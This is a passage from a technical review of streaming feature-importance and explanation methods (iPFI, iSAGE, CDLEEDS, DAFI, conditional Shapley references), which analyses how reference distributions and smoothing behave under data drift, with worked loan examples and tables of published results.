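iSAGE puts the features in a random order and adds them one at a time. Suppose an applicant defaults, so the outcome is 1, and the loss is the absolute error. The running average prediction is 0.30, so the loss starts at 0.70. With the applicant's debt and an income drawn from storage, the model predicts 0.50, so the loss falls to 0.50 and debt gets a contribution of 0.20. With the applicant's income added, the model predicts 0.80, so the loss falls to 0.20 and income gets a contribution of 0.30. If debt's running score was 0.10 and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the score becomes 0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.101. The next applicant gets a new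 random order, and over many rows the orders average out as the Shapley formula requires.

### How long old rows stay in the reference

Fumagalli and colleagues compare two ways of choosing the stored row. Uniform sampling gives every earlier row the same chance. A program with limited memory can do this by keeping a fixed-size store, called a reservoir, and admitting new rows with lower and lower probability as the stream gets longer. Geometric sampling also uses a reservoir but admits every new row, replacing a stored row chosen at random.

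Suppose the population shifts suddenly and $k$ new rows then arrive. In a geometric reservoir of $L$ rows, an old row survives each replacement with probability $1-1/L$, so the expected share of old rows is $(1-1/L)^k$. With uniform sampling and $n$ rows from before the shift, it is $n/(n+k)$.

| New rows since the shift | Geometric, 100 stored rows | Geometric, 1,000 stored rows | Uniform, 10,000 earlier rows |
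|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 37% | 91% |
| 3,000 | under 0.1% | 5% | 77% |

A geometric reservoir takes the same time to replace its rows at any point in the stream, whereas a uniform sample takes longer the longer the stream has run. After 10,000 old rows, a uniform sample needs another 190,000 new ones before the old share falls to 5%.

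An interventional attribution is linear in the reference distribution, so for a frozen model its expected value is the average of the attributions against the old and recent samples, weighted by their shares of the reference. In the earlier loan example, the applicant's income had an attribution of +0.20 against the old sample and −0.10 against the recent one. The expected attribution becomes negative when the old share drops below a third, which takes about 110 new applicants with the 100-row reservoir and 20,000 with uniform sampling.

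A sliding window of the last 100 rows would drop old rows even faster, with none left after 100 arrivals. But neighboring rows in a stream often resemble each other, and a geometric reservoir of the same size covers a longer stretch of time.

### Reservoir size and smoothing rate

The reservoir size $L$ sets how quickly the reference turns over, and the smoothing rate $\alpha$ sets how quickly old contributions lose weight. Both delay a global score. After $k$ new rows, the share of the running score that still rests on comparisons with old reference rows is

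$$(1-\alpha)^k+\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{k}(1-\alpha)^{k-j}\Bigl(1-\frac1L\Bigr)^{j-1}.$$

The first term comes from contributions made before the shift. The sum comes from later contributions that happened to draw an old row.

With 100 stored rows and $\alpha=0.01$, this share is 74% after 100 new rows and 20% after 300, although the reservoir itself is only 5% old by then. With $\alpha=0.001$, the share after 300 rows is still 82%. A team that shrinks its reservoir to get faster scores will gain almost nothing if slow smoothing causes most of the delay. (A lender who uses the reservoir as a SHAP background for single applicants doesn't need the smoothing at all, so only the reservoir size matters.)

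Faster smoothing (a larger $\alpha$) makes the score noisier. If the contributions are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the running score settles at $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$, which is 0.071$\sigma$ for $\alpha=0.01$ and 0.022$\sigma$ for $\alpha=0.001$. Making $\alpha$ ten times smaller cuts the noise to about a third but makes the smoothing delay ten times longer.

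An experiment in the supplement to the iPFI paper shows both effects. Fumagalli and colleagues changed the rule behind the outcomes after the first 15,000 of 20,000 rows in an artificial stream. With geometric sampling, the median error before the change was 0.061 for the slower setting, $\alpha=0.001$, and 0.128 for the faster one, $\alpha=0.01$. After the change, it was 0.246 for the slower setting and 0.077 for the faster one. They consider values between 0.001 and 0.01 reasonable and advise choosing one to suit the task.

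### The theorems assume that the inputs don't drift

The iPFI theorems assume that the rows are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. If the model is also fixed, the expected score falls short of the true importance by a fraction $(1-\alpha)^{t-t_0+1}$, where $t_0$ is the first row that gets a score. With $\alpha=0.001$, the shortfall is still about 37% after 1,000 rows. It arises because the proof starts the running score at zero. The paper's definition instead starts it at the first contribution, which avoids the shortfall.

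For a model that changes, Fumagalli and colleagues bound the bias by $\delta_S+\delta$ plus a term that shrinks with time. Here $\delta$ is the largest average difference between the outputs of the current model and any earlier one, and $\delta_S$ is the same quantity with the feature's values replaced. The bound is useful while a model is converging, but it is large if the model has changed a lot. It doesn't cover a shift in the inputs.

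Once the score has settled, its variance is of order $\alpha\log(1/\alpha)$ for uniform sampling and at most of order $\alpha+1/L$ for geometric sampling. The second bound can be tightened to order $\alpha$ for any reservoir size, so smoothing can remove the noise even when the reservoir is small. The $1/L$ term appears because the proof drops a factor. Two contributions that are $d$ rows apart can share a stored row only if that row has survived $d$ replacements, which has probability $(1-1/L)^d$. Keeping this factor in the sum gives the tighter bound, which fits the parameter test in the supplement, where reservoir length had little effect on the scores.

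The three iSAGE theorems assume a fixed model, a stationary stream and independent draws from the true reference distribution. Muschalik and colleagues acknowledge that a theory for changing streams would need strong assumptions. Their first theorem is that the score converges to the SAGE value as the stream and the number of draws per row grow, but they prove only that its expected value does. With a fixed $\alpha$, the score keeps fluctuating, and its variance is of order $\alpha$ by the second theorem. By the third, iSAGE approaches ordinary SAGE when $\alpha=1/t$, but this setting gives old and new rows similar weight, so iSAGE no longer responds quickly to drift.

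### iPFI with and without drift

Experiment A tests iPFI without drift. Fumagalli and colleagues trained a model on each of five datasets, kept it fixed, and fed the rows to iPFI in ten random orders. They compared the resulting scores with those from ordinary PFI on the whole dataset. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the normalized scores over all features.

| Dataset and model | Median error, uniform | Median error, geometric |
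|---|---|---|
| Artificial loan applications (agrawal), boosted trees | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Electricity prices (elec2), boosted trees | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| Incomes (adult), boosted trees | 0.126 | 0.114 |
| Bank marketing calls (bank), neural network | 0.126 | 0.132 |
| Bike rentals (bike), boosted trees | 0.022 | 0.019 |

The two sampling methods did about equally well, so favoring recent rows cost little accuracy when there was no drift to follow.

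In experiment B, the model was an adaptive random forest, a set of decision trees that learns row by row and replaces trees when their performance changes. The data stream came from agrawal, which generates artificial loan applications with nine features and labels them using one of ten decision rules. After 10,000 of 20,000 rows, the researchers made one of two changes. In "function-drift" they switched the decision rule, for example from one that uses salary and age to one that uses education and age, and left the inputs unchanged. In "feature-drift" they swapped the values of two important features, education and age, with those of two unimportant ones, car and salary.

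The comparison this time was with interval PFI, which recalculates ordinary PFI at set intervals from the rows in each interval. iPFI followed both changes, but Fumagalli and colleagues' claim that it "instantly detects" them is too strong for $\alpha=0.001$, the setting used for the reported errors. At that setting, contributions from before the change still carry 37% of the weight 1,000 rows later. After the feature swap, the median error rose from 0.023 to 0.047 and the upper quartile from 0.049 to 0.125.

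Experiment C isolates the sampling method. The stream was elec2, which has 45,312 records from the electricity market in New South Wales, eight features, and the task of predicting whether the price will rise or fall. After 20,000 rows, the researchers swapped the most important feature with a randomly chosen one. They compared uniform and geometric sampling with the same kind of model, the same swap and the same smoothing rate. The supplement reports the errors for this experiment and for the agrawal streams, here after the drift and with $\alpha=0.001$:

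| Planted change | Do the inputs change? | Median error, uniform | Median error, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrawal, three different rule changes | No | 0.024, 0.072, 0.032 | 0.022, 0.074, 0.029 |
| agrawal, features swapped | Yes | 0.087 | 0.047 |
| elec2, features swapped suddenly | Yes | 0.353 | 0.037 |
| elec2, features swapped gradually | Yes | 0.321 | 0.037 |

The rule changes serve as a control because they leave the inputs unchanged. Old and new rows are then equally good replacements, so the sampling method makes almost no difference. It matters only when the inputs change. On elec2, geometric sampling brought the error back to 0.037, its level before the swap, while uniform sampling left it more than nine times as high. Uniform sampling could not recover in the time available, because 44% of its draws at the end of the stream still came from before the swap.

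The benefit varies a great deal, though. On the agrawal stream, the geometric reservoir roughly halved the error at $\alpha=0.001$, but at $\alpha=0.01$ the errors were nearly equal (0.046 and 0.043). Uniform sampling drew about two thirds of its rows, on average, from before the swap on both agrawal and elec2, so the share of old rows can't explain why the error was so much larger on elec2. The particular features and how the model uses them must matter too.

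Interval PFI is also an odd "ground truth" for this comparison, because it takes its replacement values from the current interval. A method with a recent reference will naturally agree with it better than one that samples the whole history. Experiment C shows that a geometric reservoir approximates the importance relative to recent data at a point where uniform sampling is still far off, but it can't show that recent data are the right comparison. The supplement derives exact importances for one agrawal rule, 0.47 for salary and 0.34 for age, but the reported drift errors all use interval PFI.

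In this case there is still a good argument for the recent reference. After the swap, the column holds a different quantity, so its old values measure the wrong thing. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that replacing current values with such old ones produces rows unlike any in the current data. However, swapped columns are more like a fault in a data pipeline than a gradual rise in a population's incomes. When incomes rise, the old values are still incomes, so comparing against them is still meaningful.

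### iSAGE against known answers

In a real stream, the correct importance of each feature at each moment is unknown, so Muschalik and colleagues built a stream where it is known. They trained six adaptive random forests, each on 20,000 rows from a different Agrawal rule, then froze the forests and computed SAGE values for each. The test stream switched at random between the six rules, and the matching forest was used each time, so the correct importance was constant between switches. Switches came every 10,000, 5,000 or 2,000 rows on average, and each setting was run 20 times.

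The comparison method was sliding-window SAGE, which stores the last $w$ labeled rows and repeatedly recomputes SAGE on them with the current model. The table shows mean squared errors for iSAGE, with $\alpha$ matched to each window length, and for the version of sliding-window SAGE that used the most computation, 20 times as much as iSAGE.

| Average rows between switches | Method | $w=100$ | $w=500$ | $w=1{,}000$ | $w=2{,}000$ |
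|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | iSAGE | 0.057 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | Sliding window | 0.066 | 0.049 | 0.078 | 0.139 |
| 5,000 | iSAGE | 0.103 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.034 |
| 5,000 | Sliding window | 0.139 | 0.191 | 0.320 | 0.582 |
| 2,000 | iSAGE | 0.094 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.051 |
| 2,000 | Sliding window | 0.151 | 0.248 | 0.420 | 0.690 |

iSAGE has the lower error in every column. Its own results also show the trade between delay and noise. With frequent switches, the error falls from 0.094 to 0.034 as the window length goes from 100 to 500, because there is less noise, then rises to 0.051 at 2,000, because the scores lag behind the switches.

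The sliding window does badly mainly because it pairs new models with old labels. Just after a switch, it runs the new forest on rows that still carry outcomes from the old rule. The forest gets many of them wrong, and the importance scores become erratic until those rows leave the window. iSAGE avoids this because it scores each row once, with the model in use when the row arrived. The sliding window's errors come in bursts, and squaring them exaggerates the gap between the methods. At $w=500$ with frequent switches, its squared error is seven times that of iSAGE, but its mean absolute error is only 1.6 times as high (0.452 against 0.284). The results also vary widely between runs, and the sliding window's 0.582 has a standard deviation of 0.971.

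A plain moving average of iSAGE's own contributions would also avoid the mismatch and would have been a fairer competitor. Without one, it's unclear how much of iSAGE's advantage comes from exponential smoothing. A moving average would even have one advantage after a switch, because it drops all the old contributions after $w$ rows, when the matched exponential average still gives them about 13% of the weight.

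The inputs didn't shift in this test, because switching between agrawal rules changes the outcomes but not the distribution of the features, as Fumagalli and colleagues say of the same generator. An old stored row was therefore as good a replacement as a new one, and uniform sampling should have done about as well as the geometric reservoir. The test is good evidence for scoring each row with the model as it was at the time and then smoothing, but it provides no evidence about moving references.

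The numbers have two smaller problems. First, the known answers used ten draws to fill in absent features, while both competitors used one. The loss of an averaged prediction generally differs from the average loss of separate predictions, so some error would remain even in an endless stream without switches. This affects both competitors, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between them. Second, for the sliding window that uses the least compute, at $w=500$ with frequent switches, the main text gives an error of 0.248. The full table gives 0.283 and lists 0.248 for the version that uses the most compute, though iSAGE is far ahead with either figure.

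The other iSAGE demonstrations are harder to score. In the original elec2 stream, the feature vicprice is zero for roughly the first 20,000 rows and then starts to vary. Both iPFI and iSAGE show the model beginning to use it, a change that a plot of the model's accuracy would not show. While the feature is constant, its importance must be zero because the algorithm replaces each zero with another zero. In a simulated water network with 29 pressure sensors, Muschalik and colleagues planted faults at two known times, and the iSAGE values clearly identified the faulty sensor. Neither demonstration compares a recent reference with a fixed one.

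### Conditional iSAGE

The conditional version has to keep learning how the features depend on each other as the data change. Muschalik and colleagues train one Hoeffding adaptive tree per feature, a decision tree that grows as rows arrive and replaces branches that no longer fit the data. The tree for income, for example, predicts income from all the other features, and each leaf keeps its own geometric reservoir. To fill in a missing income, the algorithm moves down the tree, following the row's own value at each split unless the feature used there is absent, in which case it picks a branch at random, in proportion to how many earlier rows went each way. At the leaf, it draws a stored income.

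The algorithm repeats this separately for each absent feature. The values it draws fit the features that are present but may not fit each other, so the method loses part of the dependence between features.

The lag is also worse for unusual rows, because a leaf's reservoir updates only when a row reaches that leaf. If a leaf stores 100 rows and receives 1% of the stream, 300 arrivals replace about three rows, and the reservoir is still 97% old, compared with 5% for a single shared reservoir of the same size. A tree can avoid this by replacing the branch, but the new leaves start with empty reservoirs and give noisy draws at first. Conditional attributions for rare profiles were already fragile when the distribution was perfectly known, as the self-employed homeowner example showed, and here their reference is also the slowest to update.

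Muschalik and colleagues tested conditional iSAGE on an agrawal stream where commission depends on salary. Applicants who earn more than 75,000 get no commission, and the rest get a random amount between 10,000 and 75,000. The decision rule uses only age and salary. Interventional iSAGE still gave commission some importance, which shows that the forest had learned to use it as a stand-in for salary. Conditional iSAGE gave commission almost no importance and attributed more to salary and age instead.

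They attribute the low score to salary already containing the information in commission. This is right when salary is already included, but Shapley values also average over orders in which commission comes before salary. In those orders, a commission of zero implies a high salary. For a model that follows the rule perfectly, with squared error as the loss, the exact conditional SAGE value of commission is about 8% of the total. The interventional value would be zero, because such a model ignores commission. A small conditional score is therefore plausible, but a score of exactly zero would have been a sign of error in the trees.

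This stream had no planted drift, so the result reflects the choice between the two value functions. Muschalik and colleagues also ran both versions on elec2, which does drift, but its correct conditional values are unknown. How well the trees adapt when the dependence between features changes remains untested.

### Work since iSAGE

Later work on streams has mostly addressed different questions. *Closed-Form Predicate-Level Shapley Attribution for Sliding-Window Aggregates* (2026) lists iPFI and iSAGE together with DeltaSHAP, a 2025 method that explains why a prediction, such as one for a monitored patient, has changed over time. The paper's own method explains a running total or average over a window of data, such as sales by region, and updates the explanation using the rows that enter and leave the window. It doesn't involve a model, so the question of which reference to use for absent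 features doesn't arise in the same form.

*Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) varies the number of available features during training and tests a fast importance score based on how well a tree's splits separate the classes. Because it uses SHAP as the ground truth, the experiment can show whether the fast score is a good substitute for SHAP, but not which background sample SHAP should use on a changing stream.

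Stefanowski (2026) reviews the field in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* and calls the incremental methods preliminary. He says that existing quality measures check an explanation at a single point in time, and that researchers still need measures for how explanations, models and data change together. His group has tried other kinds of explanation on drifting streams. One study follows prototypes, typical examples that represent a model's predictions, and measures how far they move after a change. Another tracks counterfactuals, the smallest input changes that would reverse a decision, for groups of similar cases.

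An experiment specifically on references would be simple to build from existing parts. It would freeze one of the agrawal forests, shift the salary distribution without changing the rule, and compute the exact interventional attributions for both the old and the new population. It could then compare fixed, uniform and geometric references on the same applicants, and any difference in the results would be due to the reference alone.

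## Deciding when an explanation has gone out of date

A lender whose model learns every day can't recompute all 100,000 of its stored explanations after every update. Most of that work would also be unnecessary, because many updates change the predictions for only some applicants. In their 2022 paper on evolving data streams, Haug and colleagues present CDLEEDS, which looks for the explanations that need recomputing and has its own moving baseline.

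### A check that needs no attributions

An applicant's attributions add up to the prediction minus the base value. If that difference changes, at least one attribution must have changed. In the earlier loan example, the difference was +0.20 against the old sample and −0.05 against the recent one, so a lender who knew only those two numbers could tell that the explanation had changed. The check even gives a minimum size. With $n$ features, a change of $\Delta$ in the difference means that some attribution moved by at least $\Delta/n$, here 0.125. (The attribution to income actually moved by 0.30.)

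This takes one model run per applicant and one for the shared baseline, whereas SHAP can take thousands. But Haug and colleagues point out that a lender would still need a new prediction for every stored applicant at every step, and that comparing two individual points in time is sensitive to noise.

### From one applicant to a neighborhood

CDLEEDS therefore uses the predictions that the model makes anyway. When a row arrives, the system stores its prediction minus the current base value. If these differences have shifted among recent rows that resemble a given applicant, the system treats that applicant's explanation as out of date. A tree sorts the rows into neighborhoods:

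1. Each node keeps a window of up to 200 of its most recent rows. Their average is the node's center.
2. A new row moves down from the top of the tree, going at each fork to the child with the more similar center, until it reaches a leaf.
3. If any row in the leaf's window has a similarity to the center below 0.95, the leaf splits. The two most dissimilar rows become the centers of two new leaves, and the other rows join whichever is closer.
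4. Otherwise, a t-test compares the average stored difference in the older half of the window with the average in the newer half. The system raises an alarm if they differ at the 1% significance level.
5. If one branch of a node receives none of the node's rows for 100 rows in a row, the system prunes the fork and the node becomes a leaf again.

The similarity measure is 1 for identical rows and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows. On the usual reading of the settings, it equals $\exp(-d^2/m)$, where $d$ is the distance and $m$ the number of features. A threshold of 0.95 then lets a row differ from the center by about 0.23 in every feature, which is a fairly wide neighborhood if the features run from 0 to 1.

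With 100 rows in each half, the two averages have to differ by about 0.37 standard deviations to set off an alarm. The test runs after every row, so even a stable stream would produce about 100 false alarms in 10,000 rows. These would tend to cluster, because successive windows share almost all their rows.

To test the pruning, Haug and colleagues removed all the rows belonging to one cluster from the second half of a 4,000-row stream, and the tree dropped that cluster. Pruning can also drop groups that are still present but rare. If a branch gets 1% of its parent's rows, there is a 37% chance after each visit that the next 100 rows all go elsewhere. When the fork forms again, the parent's window supplies only about two rows for the rare group, too few for a useful t-test. CDLEEDS also calls for a recalculation whenever an applicant reaches a new leaf, so a rare profile may cause more extra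 recalculations than missed changes.

### A baseline that follows the average applicant

For the base value, CDLEEDS runs the current model on an exponentially weighted average of all the inputs so far:

$$\phi_t^0=f_t(m_t),\qquad m_t=\beta x_t+(1-\beta)m_{t-1}.$$

iPFI smooths its scores this way, and Haug and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001. A row's weight therefore halves every $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.999$, or about 693, rows. When 3,000 rows have arrived after a sudden shift, rows from before it still carry 5% of the total weight, the same turnover as in the 1,000-row geometric reservoir of the previous section.

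The half-life is about three and a half times the length of the 200-row test window, but the window counts only rows that reach the leaf. If a leaf receives every row, its window spans 200 rows of the stream, and the average input moves 18% of the way to its new level in that time. If a leaf receives only 5% of the rows, its window spans 4,000 rows, and the average input moves 98% of the way.

Suppose the loan model stays frozen and its base value moves from 0.60 toward 0.85 after a sudden shift. In the busy leaf, the two halves of the window differ by at most about 0.02 on average, a gap the test can detect only if the predictions in that neighborhood are nearly identical. In the quiet leaf, they differ by up to 0.17. The test therefore detects the moving base value better in quiet neighborhoods, but it needs thousands of rows from the stream to do so.

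Haug and colleagues argue that this baseline is better than a static sample because it adjusts to drift automatically, but they do not test the claim by running the system with a fixed baseline. Their earlier paper, *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021), compared six kinds of baseline on five fixed tabular datasets by replacing the highest-rated features with noise and measuring how far the model's accuracy fell. Baselines close to the data, such as the training average, generally did better than uniform random values or the most distant row. Some baselines differed from row to row, but none changed over time, and the paper leaves changing distributions to future work.

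### The recalculation experiment

In the main test of whether CDLEEDS saves computation, Haug and colleagues trained a logistic regression on a data stream. They computed SHAP values for 100 random observations at the start, then recomputed an observation's values only when CDLEEDS raised an alarm in its neighborhood or moved it to a new leaf. They compared the stored values with the true SHAP values at every step. One data set, the answers to an IQ test, contains natural drift. In the other three, they created drift by shuffling the values of the features most informative about the target.

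| Data | Recalculations avoided | Average steps between recalculations | Average deviation from true SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes (Adult) | 80% | 5 | 0.10 |
| Bank marketing calls | 96% | 23 | 0.16 |
| IQ test answers | 96% | 25 | 0.45 |
| Electricity prices | 56% | 2.3 | 0.11 |

The third column follows directly from the second, and it suggests comparing CDLEEDS with a fixed schedule, which the paper doesn't do. Recomputing the bank explanations every 23 steps would take as much computation as CDLEEDS. A logistic regression that learns from one row at a time usually changes little in 23 steps, so a fixed schedule might work just as well.

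Haug and colleagues call the deviations negligible compared with attributions as large as 17.5 in the income data and −24 in the electricity data, but those are extreme values. An error of 0.10 is large if never recalculating the attribution would have produced an error of only 0.15, and the paper doesn't report the error without recalculation. It also doesn't specify the reference for the SHAP values. If the reference was a fixed sample, some alarms were caused by changes in the CDLEEDS baseline that didn't affect the attributions.

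*AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison with a timer for a related kind of explanation, which covers why a computer server's anomaly score has changed since the previous reading. In a test on public data, its system computed a new explanation when the score strayed unusually far from its own moving average or when the last explanation was 60 steps old, which happened at about 6% of steps. On three servers, every labeled anomaly contained at least one new explanation, compared with 83% for a timer and 86% for a random schedule with the same number of explanations. On a second data set, the figures were 75%, 53% and 40%.

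These results show that a trigger can produce new explanations at better times than a timer can. However, the experiment favored a trigger based on the score, because anomalies tend to move the score. It also measured whether an explanation was new, not whether the previous one had become wrong. Evaluating CDLEEDS would require the same comparison, with attribution error as the measure.

### Changes that leave the sum alone

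If the prediction minus the base value changes, the attributions must have changed, but they can also change when this difference stays the same. The loan score, 0.02 × income − 0.01 × debt, can show this. As before, the applicant earns 50, owes 20 and scores 0.80, and the average income rises from 40 to 55. This time the average debt also rises, from 20 to 50.

| | Old reference | New reference |
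|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Attribution to income | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Attribution to debt | 0 | +0.30 |
| Prediction minus base value | +0.20 | +0.20 |

Once the moving baseline has caught up, the difference that CDLEEDS tests is exactly what it was before, even though income now hurts the applicant instead of helping. An alarm could still go off while the baseline is catching up, if the two averages move at different speeds. With an exponentially weighted average and a sudden shift, they move at the same speed (apart from noise), so the base value stays at about 0.60.

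Retraining can change an attribution even when the baseline, the prediction and the base value stay the same. Suppose two features are near-duplicates and the model switches from $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ to $f(x_1,x_2)=x_2$. For the input $(1,1)$ and the baseline $(0,0)$, both models have a prediction of 1 and a base value of 0, but the whole attribution moves from the first feature to the second. Models trained on correlated features can easily make such a switch.

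*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) shows that if two inputs have different predictions, they also have different attributions, but inputs with different attributions can have the same prediction. Its counterexample swaps the ranges of two features in a model that adds them together. The distribution of predictions stays the same, but the two features' attributions swap.

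Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, measured a similar case with a frozen classifier for graphs, which are networks of nodes and links. The classifier could recognize a class from either of two patterns. As planted drift wore away one pattern, the explanations shifted to the other within a step or two of the pattern losing its use. Accuracy fell only much later, a median of 33 steps after that point. (The inputs were changing here, so this isn't one case explained twice.)

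Rajkumar and colleagues acknowledge that their controller can miss a change in the attributions when the score and the overall inputs stay steady. Their age limit at least prevents an old explanation from being shown indefinitely. A lender could also recompute a random sample of stored explanations after each model update. If none of 60 has changed by more than some tolerance, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all stored explanations have. This check requires no assumption about the sum, but a small sample can easily miss a change confined to a rare group.

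### The output at an average input

The base value in CDLEEDS is the output at the average input, which can differ from the average output that SHAP uses, as Hentschel's example showed. With a logistic regression that returns a probability, CDLEEDS can therefore miss a large shift. Suppose every applicant starts with log-odds of −2, a default risk of 12%. Later, half have log-odds of −5 (a risk of 0.7%) and half have log-odds of +1 (73%). The average risk has tripled to 37%, but the average log-odds are still −2, so the output at the average input is still 12%. The stored differences for a given applicant wouldn't change, and CDLEEDS would raise no alarm.

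Decision trees can produce the opposite error. Suppose a tree returns 1 for incomes above 50 and 0 otherwise. When the average income rises from 49.9 to 50.1, the output at the average jumps from 0 to 1, although the share of applicants above 50 may hardly have changed. The jump changes the stored differences in every leaf and can set off alarms everywhere. An average can also describe an applicant who couldn't exist, such as one who is 0.6 of a homeowner, and it leaves out how the features depend on each other, as the covariance example showed.

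The recalculation experiment was unlikely to reveal any of this. Attributions of 17.5 and −24 are impossible for a model that returns a probability, so the SHAP values must have been on the log-odds scale. A logistic regression is linear on that scale, so its output at the average input equals its average output. Haug and colleagues used a decision tree that learns from a stream in most of their other experiments, but those experiments didn't compare anything with SHAP values.

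### What an old explanation loses

How much all this matters depends on how quickly old explanations lose their value. Ozechi (2026) tested this in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, using card transactions and an isolation forest, which flags unusual rows by how few random splits it takes to separate them from the rest. Ozechi took the five features ranked most important in the old model's explanation, replaced them with their typical values, and measured how much a retrained model's score changed. The change was 72% to 77% as large as with the top features from the retrained model's own explanation, and about 14 to 16 times as large as with random features.

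The shortfall was already there in the first of the four periods and didn't grow. This suggests that it comes from changing the model more than from the passage of time, which would be a reason to recompute explanations after retraining rather than wait for a drift alarm. But the evidence is thin. The measured drift in the inputs increased only modestly over the four periods, and the study didn't measure how much two forests trained on the same data would disagree by chance. The explanation method also doesn't use a reference distribution, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a reference gets old.

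Counterfactual explanations are easier to check than attributions because they state what the model would output for a changed input. If an explanation tells an applicant that an income of 60 would have led to approval, the lender can run the current model with that income. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, run this check on each stored explanation and adjust it if the model no longer gives the stated outcome or gives it a probability below 0.6. On artificial streams with gradual drift, over 99% of the maintained explanations were valid at the end. An attribution includes no such statement, so the only way to be sure it's still right is to compute it again.

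### Drift-Aware Feature Importance

*Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* presents Drift-Aware Feature Importance (DAFI), a method that computes importance with SHAP when it detects drift in the data and otherwise with mean decrease in impurity (MDI), a fast tree-based score. For each feature, DAFI finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the current and previous training batches (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). It adds up these gaps and runs SHAP if the total exceeds a threshold.

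The table shows the results for an adaptive random forest. A match means that the most important features, those making up 80% of the total according to SHAP, appeared in the same order. The last column is an additional calculation of the expected score if a coin toss, weighted to give the same running time as DAFI, decided when to run SHAP.

| Data | Time saved compared with SHAP | Matches, MDI alone | Matches, DAFI | Matches, coin toss |
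|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile network | 55% | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Electricity prices | 35% | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Weather | 34% | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

DAFI matches SHAP much more often than MDI does, but whenever it runs SHAP, the match is automatically perfect. The same is true of the coin toss, which matches SHAP better than DAFI does on all three data sets. The drift detector therefore doesn't improve the match rate here beyond what DAFI gains by running SHAP some of the time.

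The threshold may be part of the reason. The experiments began with three features and ended with six, while the threshold stayed the same. For the electricity and weather data it was 1, so the average gap per feature had to exceed 0.33 at the start but only 0.17 at the end. This makes SHAP more likely to run late in the stream, when it is also much slower. In a separate test on the electricity data, SHAP took 61 seconds with three features and 2,982 with eight. Each batch is also compared only with the one before, so a slow drift can become large without ever crossing the threshold.

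SHAP and MDI also measure different things, and MDI doesn't use a reference. So an operator who sees a feature's importance jump when drift begins can't tell whether the model now relies on it more or DAFI has only switched methods.

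## References learned from the data

A lender who uses interventional attributions can keep the reference current by replacing stored rows. Conditional attributions also need an up-to-date estimate of how the features depend on each other, such as the distribution of debt among people with the same income. Conditional iSAGE gets this estimate from trees that update as rows arrive, but most methods fit a model once, and the fit goes out of date if the dependence changes.

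### A Gaussian reference before and after a shift

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, compare several estimates. The simplest treats the features as jointly Gaussian, meaning that each has a bell-shaped distribution and all relations between them are linear. Fitting it takes only the mean of each feature and the covariance of each pair, which for 28 features comes to 434 numbers. Write $\mu$ for the means, $\Sigma$ for the covariances, $S$ for the features present and $\bar S$ for those absent. The absent features then have the average

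$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}\mid x_S]=\mu_{\bar S}+B\,(x_S-\mu_S),\qquad\text{where } B=\Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}.$$

The matrix $B$ holds the slopes from a linear regression of the absent features on the present ones. For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the slope is $\rho$ and the average of $x_2$ given $x_1$ is $\rho x_1$. If the correlation is 0.8 and $x_1=2$, that average is 1.6. If the correlation falls to 0.2, the correct average is 0.4, but a model fitted before the shift still uses 1.6. The values it draws also vary too little, with a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 0.98.

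For a model that returns $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$, the prediction at the input $(2,1)$ is 1 and the base value is 0. The conditional attribution to $x_1$ is ½ × [(2$\rho$ − 0) + (1 − 1)] = $\rho$, which leaves 1 − $\rho$ for $x_2$.

| Reference used after the shift | Average filled in for $x_2$ | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (correlation 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
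| Fitted before the shift (correlation 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| No dependence assumed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this example, the outdated model has a larger error than a method that ignores dependence whenever the correlation has changed by more than the absolute value of the new correlation.

Neither tests on single features nor the check that CDLEEDS relies on would detect this shift. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* uses a linear model to show that conditional Shapley values respond to such changes, but they do so only if someone re-estimates the dependence.

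### Copulas and nearest neighbors

Incomes and debts rarely follow a bell curve. A Gaussian copula allows for this by converting each feature's values to ranks and the ranks to values on a bell curve. It then estimates the correlations, draws the absent features as before, and converts the draws back to the original scale. This still takes little computation. *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (2021) points out that this method handles any distribution of a single feature but only a narrow range of dependence between features. The paper instead uses vine copulas, which build up the joint distribution from pairs of features.

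The nearest-neighbor method in Aas and colleagues' paper makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It fills in the absent features from stored rows, weighted by $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a row's distance from the applicant on the present features. Only the bandwidth $\sigma$ has to be fitted. A small bandwidth relies on a few close rows and gives noisy results, while a very large one gives the interventional function. Aas and colleagues choose the bandwidth with a statistical criterion that balances fit against complexity. Ideally this requires a separate search for every subset and every applicant, and even their shortcut is slow. With a fixed bandwidth of 0.1, the method takes about as long as ordinary SHAP.

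A narrow bandwidth needs a lot of data. In the Gaussian example, 2,000 stored rows are equivalent to only about 38 equally weighted rows for an applicant with $x_1=2$. The latest 200 rows are equivalent to fewer than four.

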